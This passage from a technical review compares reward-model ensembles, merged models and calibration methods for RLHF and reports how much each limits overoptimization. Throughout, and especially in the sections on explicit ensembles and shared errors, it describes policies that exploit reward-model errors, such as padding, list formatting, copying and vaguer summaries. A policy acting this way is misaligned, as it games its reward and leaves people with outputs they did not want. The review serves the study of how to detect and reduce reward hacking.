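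Shared pretraining is still a problem, even if it doesn't make disagreement useless. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* found that the random seed used in pretraining strongly influences the policies later trained against the reward models. Ensemble members built from one pretrained model share the same pretraining seed, so their disagreement cannot reflect this source of variation.

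### Ten reward heads on one backbone

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured how much reward scores vary when only the final layer differs. They trained one complete reward model, based on Gemma-2B-IT, on about 50,000 preference pairs from a mix of public datasets. They then froze the underlying language model, added nine more linear heads and trained only the heads, which have 2,048 weights each.

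They scored responses from the ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferred answers. For the preferred responses, the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged above 4 in every category. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, which is large on the Bradley-Terry scale.

Arbitrary constants could explain some of this variance, so the researchers also looked at the gap between the preferred and rejected response, which constants cannot affect. The gap varied substantially too. This check does not rule out differences in scale, because a head that doubled another head's scores would add variance even though it ranked every response identically.

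The heads all take the same features from a frozen language model and can differ only in how they weight those features. If the language model represents a confident false answer and a confident true one in nearly the same way, every head will score them nearly the same. The variance across heads therefore misses errors that come from the language model, even where separately fine-tuned reward models might have disagreed. Because the heads are linear, averaging their weights would give the same score as averaging their outputs, so merging them would lose only the spread.

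The study never tested whether the variance predicts which scores are wrong. It did use the variance to train policies. The researchers modified PPO by multiplying the usual penalty for drift by the variance of the ten scores:

reward − β × variance × log(new probability of the response / starting probability)

The policy can therefore move freely toward responses on which the heads agree, but pays more to move toward responses on which they differ. The researchers trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with each method, setting β so that both kinds moved about equally far from the starting policy. A larger reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, judged the results:

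| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of reward between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

Weighting by variance made bad outcomes rarer, but the difference in average reward was not statistically significant. The experiment did not include a comparison in which the variances were shuffled among the responses. Without one, it cannot show that the heads disagreed on the responses they scored wrongly, because an uneven penalty might have helped for other reasons. The responses were also at most 32 tokens long, which limits some kinds of reward hacking.

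Under the accompanying theorem, the variance-weighted method is less likely to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The theorem assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent random error of known variance, which excludes shared errors.

The researchers also trained two other policies using a different kind of uncertainty. They had large language models estimate the range of scores that a diverse population might give a text's style. The share of policies worse than the starting one fell in all six combinations of policy and scoring model, in one case from 36% to 7% and in another only from 48% to 41%. But the training rewards were random draws from the estimated range, and the true reward was its midpoint. Its width therefore measured the noise correctly by construction, which nobody can assume of the disagreement in a real ensemble.

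### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

*RewardUQ* asks which uncertainty estimates are best, again without training any policy. It compares four designs:

- 20 small neural networks as heads on one frozen language model
- eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of a shared model
- one model run 20 times with different units randomly switched off (dropout), using a reward derived from how much fine-tuning changed the response's probability
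- one linear head with a Bayesian estimate of how uncertain its weights are

Each design gives a response both a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. A good estimator is confident on many pairs that it ranks correctly and few that it ranks wrongly. If a is the overall accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs that are confident and right or confident and wrong, the ranking score is

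CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46. The score also rises with accuracy alone. If a model's intervals had zero width, every prediction would count as confident, and the model would score 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%. A higher rank therefore does not necessarily mean a better uncertainty estimate.

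Calibration is measured separately. One measure compares the predicted probabilities with how often the predictions are right, and another is how far the true frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. Very wide bounds would score well on the second measure but be useless for finding errors, which is one reason to look at confident predictions too.

The researchers trained the four designs on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models further trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the 20-head ensemble on one dataset.

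The starting model and its size made more difference than the design. The two designs that depend on a frozen language model did worse than the other two when it was a general model, but much better when it was already a reward model. Part of this gain was higher accuracy, but the share of confident correct predictions also rose. Larger models brought diminishing returns, because confident errors did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose. Most designs were reasonably well calibrated, though the 20-head ensemble's bounds became much worse on the largest general model, which has 32 billion parameters.

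These results suggest that a small spread can mean quite different things depending on the underlying model. They are weaker evidence about what merging loses, because the comparison did not include separately and fully fine-tuned reward models like the ones Ramé and colleagues merge.

### What fixed data cannot show

A fixed test set measures errors on existing responses, but optimizing a policy produces new ones. Disagreement might mark errors better on those new responses than on test pairs, or worse if all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

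Fixed tests also usually count every wrongly ranked pair, even though a policy gains only from responses that the reward model overrates and needs only a few of them. Best-of-n sampling with n = 12,500 can find an error that occurs in one response in 12,500. Such an error would appear only a few times in a test set as large as the one Formenti and colleagues used, and would barely affect its averages.

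The search can also change how much error a given amount of disagreement indicates. Afrin and Shihab extend their best-of-n bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything the search has already found. They note that this condition can fail during policy training.

In one example of such a change, Formenti and colleagues trained a language model to write alternative responses that would make the five preference models disagree, and trained the model writing the original responses to prevent this. They set a variance threshold that 10% of pairs exceeded before training, and 33.7% exceeded it afterward. The ensemble wrongly ranked roughly 44% of the pairs above the threshold before training and about 30% afterward. Its error rate over all pairs also fell, from 34.3% to 19.4%. The error rate measured above the threshold on the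 original responses would therefore have been too high for the new ones.

In that experiment, one of the models searched for disagreement. If a policy earns a high score only when the ensemble members agree, training instead pushes it toward responses that all of them overrate.

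## Calibration and uncertainty in merged models

Merged classifiers often match ensembles in accuracy, but in the best-known test only the ensembles became better calibrated. Most of the evidence comes from image and text classifiers, not reward models. It also concerns a merged model's confidence in its own answers, which differs from disagreement between the original models.

### The original model soup test

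A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and adding up, over the bins,

(share of predictions in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

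If half of the predictions have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 5%.

Wortsman and colleagues tested calibration with 20 copies of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures. They fine-tuned every copy with the same settings but a different random seed, because the settings can affect calibration. They compared a uniform average of the weights with an ensemble that averages the models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Both methods improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration.

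Wortsman and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number chosen on validation data. A number above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its answers. Calibrating each CLIP model this way before combining them had no effect on the accuracy of either the merged model or the ensemble.

Rahaman and Thiery explain why averaging predictions changes confidence. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the predicted probability of yes, and let Y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. They define a model's deviation from calibration as the average of

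(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)

This is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, then

ensemble's deviation = members' average deviation − 2 × (average variance of the members' probabilities)

So disagreement makes the ensemble less confident. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, as neural networks often are, but worsens it if they are already calibrated or underconfident. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's tests, the members had trained on blends of images, which tends to make networks underconfident. Averaging the predictions of 20 members raised the ECE from 3.3% to 5.5%.

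This identity doesn't apply exactly to the CLIP test, because Wortsman and colleagues averaged logits, not probabilities. But averaging logits makes their result more informative about merging. If the merged model's logits had closely matched the mean logits, as the Taylor argument implies for models with similar weights, the merged model and the ensemble would have been about equally well calibrated. They were not, so the merged model's logits must have differed from the mean in a way that did not show in its accuracy.

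The same could happen with reward models. The gap between two scores is the logit in the Bradley-Terry model, so averaging an ensemble's scores also averages logits. Poor calibration would do little harm, though, if the merged model's gaps were all too large by the same factor. Dividing every score by a constant T doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling selects, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as multiplying the penalty strength β by T. For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot fix a reward model that ranks responses wrongly.

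A single temperature may also be wrong for an optimized policy's responses. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained on small datasets became more overconfident on images less like their training data. A temperature chosen on ordinary validation data would then be too low for unfamiliar inputs.

### Mixed results since then

Later work shows that merging can improve calibration. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) merged two image classifiers trained on different parts of a dataset, after rearranging the hidden units of one to match the other. The paper reports that the merged model was far better calibrated than either original and about as well calibrated as their ensemble, although its accuracy was not competitive. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

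Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, ran a more detailed comparison on a 421-million-parameter text model that chooses between written options. They trained four specialists from one released model, each with extra data for a different skill, such as ignoring instructions inserted into the text. They combined the specialists in several ways, using one fixed temperature throughout. The last column gives the share of each specialist's improvement at its own skill that the combination kept, averaged over the four skills.

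| Model | ECE | Specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on their own (average) | 3.8% | 100% |
| Merged model | 2.6% | 52% |
| Ensemble, geometric mean of probabilities | 2.2% | 36% |
| Ensemble, ordinary mean of probabilities | 1.5% | 28% |

Taking the geometric mean of probabilities is equivalent to averaging logits, so the third row is the closest match to averaging reward scores. The merged model's calibration is close to that row's, and averaging probabilities gave better calibration than both. But these differences may be due to chance, because two models that Khan and colleagues trained on all the data, differing only in their seeds, had ECEs of 5.0% and 1.4%.

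The last column is more surprising, because merging kept more of what a single specialist had learned than either ensemble did. The simplified two-layer network from the theory above predicts the opposite order. In that network, a feature that one model in four learns keeps 25% of its weight under prediction averaging and only about 6% after merging. These percentages can't be compared directly with accuracy, which doesn't rise in proportion to a feature's weight, and the uncertainty ranges for the merged model and the geometric mean overlap. If run-specific errors behave like these skills, merging will remove fewer of them than the theory suggests. They may not behave alike, because each specialist learned its skill from extra training data, while a run-specific error can come from something as minor as the order of the data.

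Khan and colleagues also merged models that differed only in their seeds, which is closer to a typical reward ensemble. Two such models gave different answers to 9.5% of the questions. Merging two of them produced a model that differed from each on 5.2% of the questions and was about as accurate. We can't tell from the merged model's answers alone which questions the original two had answered differently.

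Their results also show that a merged model can be nearly as accurate as a fine-tuned one but much less well calibrated. Halfway between the released weights and those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, accuracy was 89.6%, three percentage points below the fine-tuned model's, but the ECE was 16.8%, compared with 4.0%. This merge averaged a model's weights before and after training, not the weights of two trained models, so the effect on a merged reward model would probably be smaller. A developer who wants to use a merged reward model's probabilities should still test their calibration directly.

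### Members that do not share a start

Merging did much worse in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026). The researchers trained ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made of linked points, such as molecules or road networks. They started each member from different random weights, then averaged the members' weights after training.

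The merged networks generally did worse than a single member. On the classification tasks, even the best merged network was less accurate than the worst single one. Merging harmed negative log-likelihood, a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, more than it harmed accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss is a loss of this kind. On the tasks that required predicting a number, the merged networks did about as badly as always guessing the same value. For one set of molecules, merging improved the negative log-likelihood, but the merged network gave almost the same uncertainty for every molecule, so it could not identify the doubtful predictions.

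The members had hardly disagreed in the first place. Compared with a single network, the ensembles assigned less than 1% more probability to the right class, whereas gains of about 20% are typical for image classifiers. Models can therefore make nearly the same predictions and still be impossible to merge. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the arbitrary order of hidden units. A tiny network shows how it happens. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose two networks both compute

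3 × relu(x) + 1 × relu(−x)

but store the two hidden units in opposite order. In the first unit, one network multiplies x by 1 and the other by −1, so the averaged weight is 0. The same happens in the second unit. The merged network outputs 0 for every x, although the two originals never disagree.

A shared starting point keeps corresponding units in the same positions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that merging independently pretrained language models gave nearly random benchmark performance, but that merging slightly outperformed an ensemble when the models continued training from a shared pretrained model.

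Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model are much more like the second case, so the graph-network result is not a reason to expect merging them to fail. But it is a reason to avoid merging separately pretrained reward models, which would otherwise be attractive because they disagree more.

Vieira and colleagues also found a case where losing disagreement does little harm. On two of their three main number-prediction datasets, nearly all of the ensemble's improvement came from its average prediction, and replacing its uncertainty estimate with that of one random member hardly changed the result. Similarly, if reward models barely disagree about an optimized policy's outputs, merging them discards little useful information, but the unmerged ensemble wouldn't have offered much protection either.

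### Merged value models

The closest of these tests to reward modeling is in *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which merged value models. A value model uses a partial response to predict the reward that the complete response will receive. The models all started from Meta's language model Llama 2 7B, and each learned to predict a different reward, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humor.

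These value models guided a language model as it wrote. At each step, the method multiplies the probability of every possible next token by exp(γV), where V is the predicted reward and γ sets the strength of the guidance, and then picks the token with the highest result. If a user wants to weight helpfulness at 70% and harmlessness at 30%, the method can either run both value models and combine their predictions in those proportions, or combine the models' weights in those proportions and run only the merged model.

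The merged value model and the ensemble produced responses with similar rewards, and their trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were nearly identical. With one type of value model, the merged model did better than the ensemble on a summarization task. With the other type, the ensemble was slightly ahead on helpfulness and humor. The merged model also adjusted at least as reliably as the ensemble when the researchers changed the weights on the objectives.

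This is good evidence that a merged model can replace the mean of an ensemble's predictions when choosing what to write. But Xie and colleagues compared the rewards of the finished responses, not the predictions, which they note "may differ in scale." Two value models can lead to similar choices even if one predicts much larger differences in value between tokens.

A merged model that matches the value models' mean also gives no information about their spread. If the value models agreed about one token and disagreed sharply about another, but their mean was the same for both, the merged model would give both tokens the same value.

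In this experiment, a wide spread in the value models' scores would often not have indicated an error. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both very helpful and very harmful, so two accurate value models should score it differently. Disagreement indicates error only when the models predict the same thing. The main evaluation used the same kind of reward that the value models had learned to predict, so it could not show whether responses exploited mistakes in that reward. A separate evaluation judged by GPT-4 compared the merged method with another merging method, not with the ensemble.

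### Selecting and weighting the members

A plain average gives every model the same weight, while other methods choose which models to include or how much weight to give each. None of the four methods below directly rewards disagreement, and some work against it.

Wortsman and colleagues mainly used a greedy soup. They sorted the models by accuracy on validation data, started with the best one, and added each of the others only if the merged model's accuracy did not fall. They also tested a learned soup, which uses gradient descent to find the mixing weights that minimize the merged model's loss on the validation data. A temperature is fitted at the same time, which adjusts the merged model's confidence to that data. A variant learns separate mixing weights for each layer.

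They compared these methods on 72 CLIP models fine-tuned with different settings to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset. They also measured accuracy on five test sets that differ from the training data, such as one made of sketches.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup of all the models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
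| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Learned soup | 80.89% | 51.07% |
| Learned soup, separate weights by layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

Every method of selecting or weighting the models improved accuracy on familiar images but reduced it on unfamiliar ones, compared with using all the models equally. For merged models, the reductions were less than one percentage point. Even a small reduction of this kind would be a disadvantage against reward hacking, which happens on unfamiliar responses. Newer methods still use validation data to choose how to combine models. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to guide a short search around averages of the models.

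A greedy soup can favor models that disagree or exclude them. Wortsman and colleagues found that merging two models helped more when fine-tuning had moved their weights in more different directions, so a greedy soup may favor some diversity. But it also excludes models whose weights are too far from the others to merge well. Suppose one reward model is slightly less accurate than the rest but is the only one that gives low scores to padded answers. If the validation data contains few padded answers, a greedy soup may well leave that model out. An explicit ensemble that used the minimum score would have benefited from keeping it.

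Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2021, weights each parameter separately. It uses the Fisher information F, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter affects a model's predictions on some sample of data. For models with parameter values θᵢ, the merged value is

Σ Fᵢθᵢ / Σ Fᵢ

If one model has θ = 1 and F = 9, and another has θ = 3 and F = 1, the merged value is 1.2, while a plain average would be 2. The formula treats each model's parameter as a normal distribution with mean θᵢ and precision Fᵢ (one divided by the variance), and finds the peak of their product. The product's precision is Σ Fᵢ, or 10 here. It would still be 10 if the second model's θ were 300, so it doesn't measure how far apart the models are.

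Fisher merging could also preserve the errors that plain merging is supposed to shrink. In the simplified two-layer network, if a model ignores a feature, a small change to either of that feature's two parameters has no effect on its output, because the other parameter is zero. Its Fisher information for both parameters is therefore zero, so only the models that use the feature affect the merged values. An error made by one model in five would keep its full strength, compared with 20% under prediction averaging and 4% under plain merging. Fisher merging would also preserve a correct judgment that only one model had learned, which is useful when merging models with different skills. The effect is less clear-cut in real networks, and it also depends on the feature appearing in the data used to compute the Fisher information.

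AdaMerging, from 2024, learns how much weight to give each model in each layer without using labels. It does this by minimizing the entropy of the merged model's predictions, which is highest when a model is undecided and falls to zero as it becomes certain. Suppose that two reward models differ about a pair of responses, with one preferring the first response by three points and the other preferring the second by one point. If the merged model follows the weighted mean, then:

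| Weights | Merged gap | Probability for the first response | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each model | 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| All on the more confident model | 3 | 95% | 0.19 |

Minimizing entropy favors putting all the weight on the more confident model, whether or not that model is right. If the two models' gaps were 3 and −3, equal weights would give the merged model a gap of zero, and shifting weight toward either model would reduce the entropy. For reward models, minimizing entropy would therefore tend to remove the small gaps that might have been a sign of disagreement. If the weights did not have to add up to one, making every gap larger could also reduce entropy.

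Neither set of experiments above measures how learned weights affect a reward model's uncertainty. Wortsman and colleagues tested their selection methods on classifiers, and Xie and colleagues merged their value models with weights chosen by the user in the comparison with ensembles.

Another approach keeps a distribution over possible merged models instead of choosing one. *ReForge* (2026) draws ten merged models from such a distribution and averages their predictions. This gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration than adding random noise to a single merged model. Information about how the weights vary can therefore be useful after merging, but running ten models requires the extra computation that merging was meant to avoid.

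### Confidence is not disagreement

A merged reward model can still give a probability that one response is better than another. The common way to express a single classifier's uncertainty, which Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, also use, is one minus the probability of its chosen answer. This depends only on the size of the gap between the two scores. Disagreement depends on how much that gap varies between models, and the two can change independently. Here are four invented pairs of responses, each scored by five reward models:

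| Pair | Members' gaps | Mean gap | Probability from the mean gap | Standard deviation of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 95% | 0 |
| B | 11, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 95% | 4 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 0 |
| D | 3, 2, 1, −2, −3 | 0.2 | 55% | 2.3 |

A merged model that follows the mean gives high confidence on pairs A and B and no clear preference on C and D, but it doesn't show that the members disagree about B and D. Pair B is the most worrying for reward hacking because one model's extreme score produces the high confidence, while the other four would each give only 73%. Averaging the members' probabilities instead of their scores would give 78% for pair B, since no single model can contribute more than 100%, but a merged model cannot provide that average either.

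Low confidence can still be a useful warning, because reward models tend to make more mistakes on close calls. But it doesn't capture all the information a second model would add. Zhou and colleagues paired large image classifiers with much smaller, separately pretrained ones and averaged their logits using learned weights. This added only 10–20% more computation and improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates, including when the large model was a model soup.

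Training reward models to predict their own uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that each member of an ensemble predicts a mean score μ and a variance σ². Vieira and colleagues give the standard formula for the total:

total variance = average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ

As in the earlier formula for probabilities, the first term is label noise and the second is disagreement. A merged model outputs one μ and one σ². Its σ² may approximate the first term, but the second can't be calculated from a single μ.

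Confidence also moves in the wrong direction when a policy exploits an error. Suppose that two responses are equally good, but one of five reward models overrates the second by s points. The mean gap is then s/5 in favor of the overrated response, and the standard deviation is 0.4s:

| Size of the error, s | Mean gap | Confidence that the overrated response is better | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
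| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 2 |
| 15 | 3 | 95% | 6 |

As the policy finds responses with larger errors, the confidence that a merged model assigns to them rises if its reward follows the mean of the individual models' rewards. Penalizing low confidence would therefore encourage the policy to exploit the error further. The standard deviation across the individual models' rewards also rises, but an explicit ensemble can subtract it from the reward.

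## Explicit ensembles under optimization

Optimizing a policy against several reward models usually works better than optimizing it against one, and averaging their scores often provides most of the gain. Lowering the reward where the models disagree gives extra protection in some experiments, mainly with noisy labels and heavy optimization, but very little in others. Neither approach reliably stops a policy from exploiting an error that all the models share.

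### Five reward models that differ only by seed

The strongest results for penalizing disagreement come from Coste and colleagues. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. It labeled the better response in each training pair, and its score for the optimized policy's responses was the gold reward. Human annotators often disagree with each other about 25% of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the same labels, including the flipped ones.

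In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With clean labels, the gold reward did not decline for any of the three aggregation rules. With noisy labels, it eventually declined when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty, even at n = 12,500.

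The responses selected at that n were still of similar quality under all three rules. Coste and colleagues counted how often each method's response had a higher gold reward than the response from optimizing a single reward model, so that 50% means no improvement. These are the win rates with noisy labels:

| Optimization | Reward-model size | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
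| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty beat the mean in every row, and by a much larger margin in PPO. With the smallest reward models, PPO against the mean was hardly better than PPO against a single model. The PPO win rates have a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points across the five single models used for comparison, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

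Conservative aggregation still needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Over 3,000 PPO steps without one, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that its final gold reward was considerably lower. The ensembles' results remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps with β at 0.01.

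In the same study, with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores on the policy's responses grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Optimizing the mean therefore moved the policy toward responses that the members scored differently. Optimizing a merged model that closely follows the mean would probably do the same.

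Testing the reward models on held-out comparisons did not show which ones were safe to optimize. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. This is a problem for any method that uses validation data to choose which models to merge. The ensemble size and the penalty strength, λ, were easier to choose. Four members did about as well as five and noticeably better than three, and a wide range of λ values worked.

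A higher gold reward did not guarantee a correct answer. In response to a sample prompt about the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated many times that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city center.

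### Reward models from separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues found much less benefit from penalizing disagreement. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose five members came from one pretraining run with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

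Two of the tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and one for helpful replies in conversations. The third rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article. A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models, scored the results. Because that model might share the reward models' errors, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data.

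In one best-of-n test, reward models pretrained separately from the selecting model exposed more than twice as much overestimation as models that shared its pretraining. The selecting model, which had 3 billion parameters, picked the best of 64 summaries. By its own scores, the average reward rose from 0.67 for a single sample to 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining gave the selected summaries 2.63 on average, and separately pretrained models gave them 2.35. The overestimate was therefore 0.25 when measured with the first group and 0.53 with the second. The true overestimate could be larger, because neither figure includes errors that all the models make.

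Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between models with different pretraining. Tests on fixed responses can therefore understate how much reward models will disagree about an optimized policy's outputs.

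That disagreement did little to help the conservative rules in best-of-n sampling. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and n = 64, these were the shares of TL;DR prompts on which the selected summary beat one from the starting policy:

| Reward | Mean | Median | Mean − standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

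A single reward model reached 85.3%. Changing how the members were pretrained mattered more than changing the aggregation rule, and the plain mean was the best rule in both rows. The conservative rules did slightly better on TL;DR with some of the smaller models. When PaLM 2 judged the TL;DR summaries instead, separate pretraining still gave significantly better results than shared pretraining. On the helpfulness task, the ensembles did not differ significantly from each other, but both did significantly better than a single reward model.

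Reward hacking was clearer with reinforcement learning. The table shows how the larger T5 model scored policies on the helpfulness task after they were trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. All policies were trained with a fixed KL penalty for the same number of steps.

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
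| Same pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Halving β let the policies move further from the starting policy, and all of them got worse. Penalizing disagreement helped a little when the ensemble members shared their pretraining, but the mean of separately pretrained members held up best. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, ensembles mostly kept improving as β fell, while a single model declined slightly at the lowest value. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, so these scores may be too high.

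### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that their policies had acquired in training and found five that ensembles did not prevent:

- On the helpfulness task, roughly half of the replies became lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists.
- On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied passages from the original post that were about twice as long as before.
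- On the news task, the summaries became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers.

The last two habits make sense because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article. All the reward models could learn this strategy, which may be why ensembles helped so little on the news task, even when their members were pretrained separately.

The TL;DR policies exaggerated preferences that were weak in the human data. Annotators had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, but the optimized summaries were much longer than even the ones annotators preferred. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every reward model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

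The analysis compared policies trained on individual members with policies trained on the ensemble's mean, so it did not show whether the minimum or the standard-deviation penalty would have weakened these habits. Either might have reduced the use of lists, which reached about 50% of replies in policies trained on three of the five individual members. If the other two members rewarded lists less, either method could have used that disagreement to lower the reward for lists.

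### Why the two papers differ

Both papers found that ensembles beat single reward models. Their results differ on whether penalizing disagreement between the reward models improves on using the mean reward, and several differences in their designs might explain this.

Diversity among the members is probably not the explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues built their shared-pretraining ensembles in much the same way as Coste and colleagues built theirs, and the aggregation rules gave similar results with those ensembles too. Model size doesn't explain it well either. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the variance penalty kept a seven-point advantage with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, a size within the range Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

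The amount of optimization better explains the best-of-n results. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 responses, while Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500. The usual formula gives KL divergences of 3.2 and 8.4 nats, respectively. A rare overestimate by one member is much less likely to appear among 64 responses than among 12,500. At the higher n, Coste and colleagues did see the mean overoptimize, but only with noisy labels and with little effect on the final win rate. The two sets of best-of-n results are therefore closer than the papers' conclusions suggest.

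A test by Afrin and Shihab fits this pattern. Five learned evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Averaged over all the evaluators, using five instead of one improved the selected answers slightly. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. A difference of one problem is too small to show that either rule beats the mean. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have detected only a large difference.

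The amount of optimization does not explain the reinforcement-learning results, because Eisenstein and colleagues also pushed some policies far enough to cause obvious reward hacking. The kind of errors in the labels may matter more. Their human labels were noisy too, but people's mistakes can follow a pattern, such as favoring longer answers, which every reward model can learn. Random flips have no pattern to learn, so their effect on unfamiliar responses may depend more on each model's seed, which would create the run-specific errors that a penalty on disagreement can detect. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the members did disagree much more from the start of PPO when the labels were noisy.

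Random label flips also make true differences in quality harder to detect. When 25% of labels are wrong, even a response that is always better wins only 75% of its comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then log 3, about 1.1 points, however large the true difference is. Run-specific errors of a point or two can easily change which response scores higher.

Coste and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model to label the data and to judge the policies. If that model overrated lists, rewarding lists did not count as an error. The experiment could therefore detect only the smaller reward models' failures to imitate the larger one, and not the biases that reward models learn from human annotators, which are the errors that ensemble members are most likely to share.

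Finally, the penalties had different forms. Coste and colleagues used half the variance, which is smaller than the standard deviation when the standard deviation is below 2 and larger when it is above 2. They therefore penalized small disagreements less and large ones more. This might account for some of the difference, but not all of it, since the minimum also failed to beat the mean in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Neither paper varied these factors separately, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

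### The conflict over pretraining

Explicit ensembles work best when their members come from separate pretraining runs, but plain weight averaging needs members that share a pretraining run. Gleave and Irving had suspected that shared pretraining made their reward models too similar, and the results above support that suspicion. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on weight-averaged reward models has considered only members that differ in fine-tuning.

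Their best-of-n results give a rough idea of how much improvement is lost to that restriction. On TL;DR and the helpfulness task, across all three model sizes, the mean of five models with shared pretraining captured between 38% and 70% of the improvement that five separately pretrained models achieved over a single one. A merged model that only matched its members' mean would capture the same share. It could do better only if merging suppressed some errors more than averaging the scores does.

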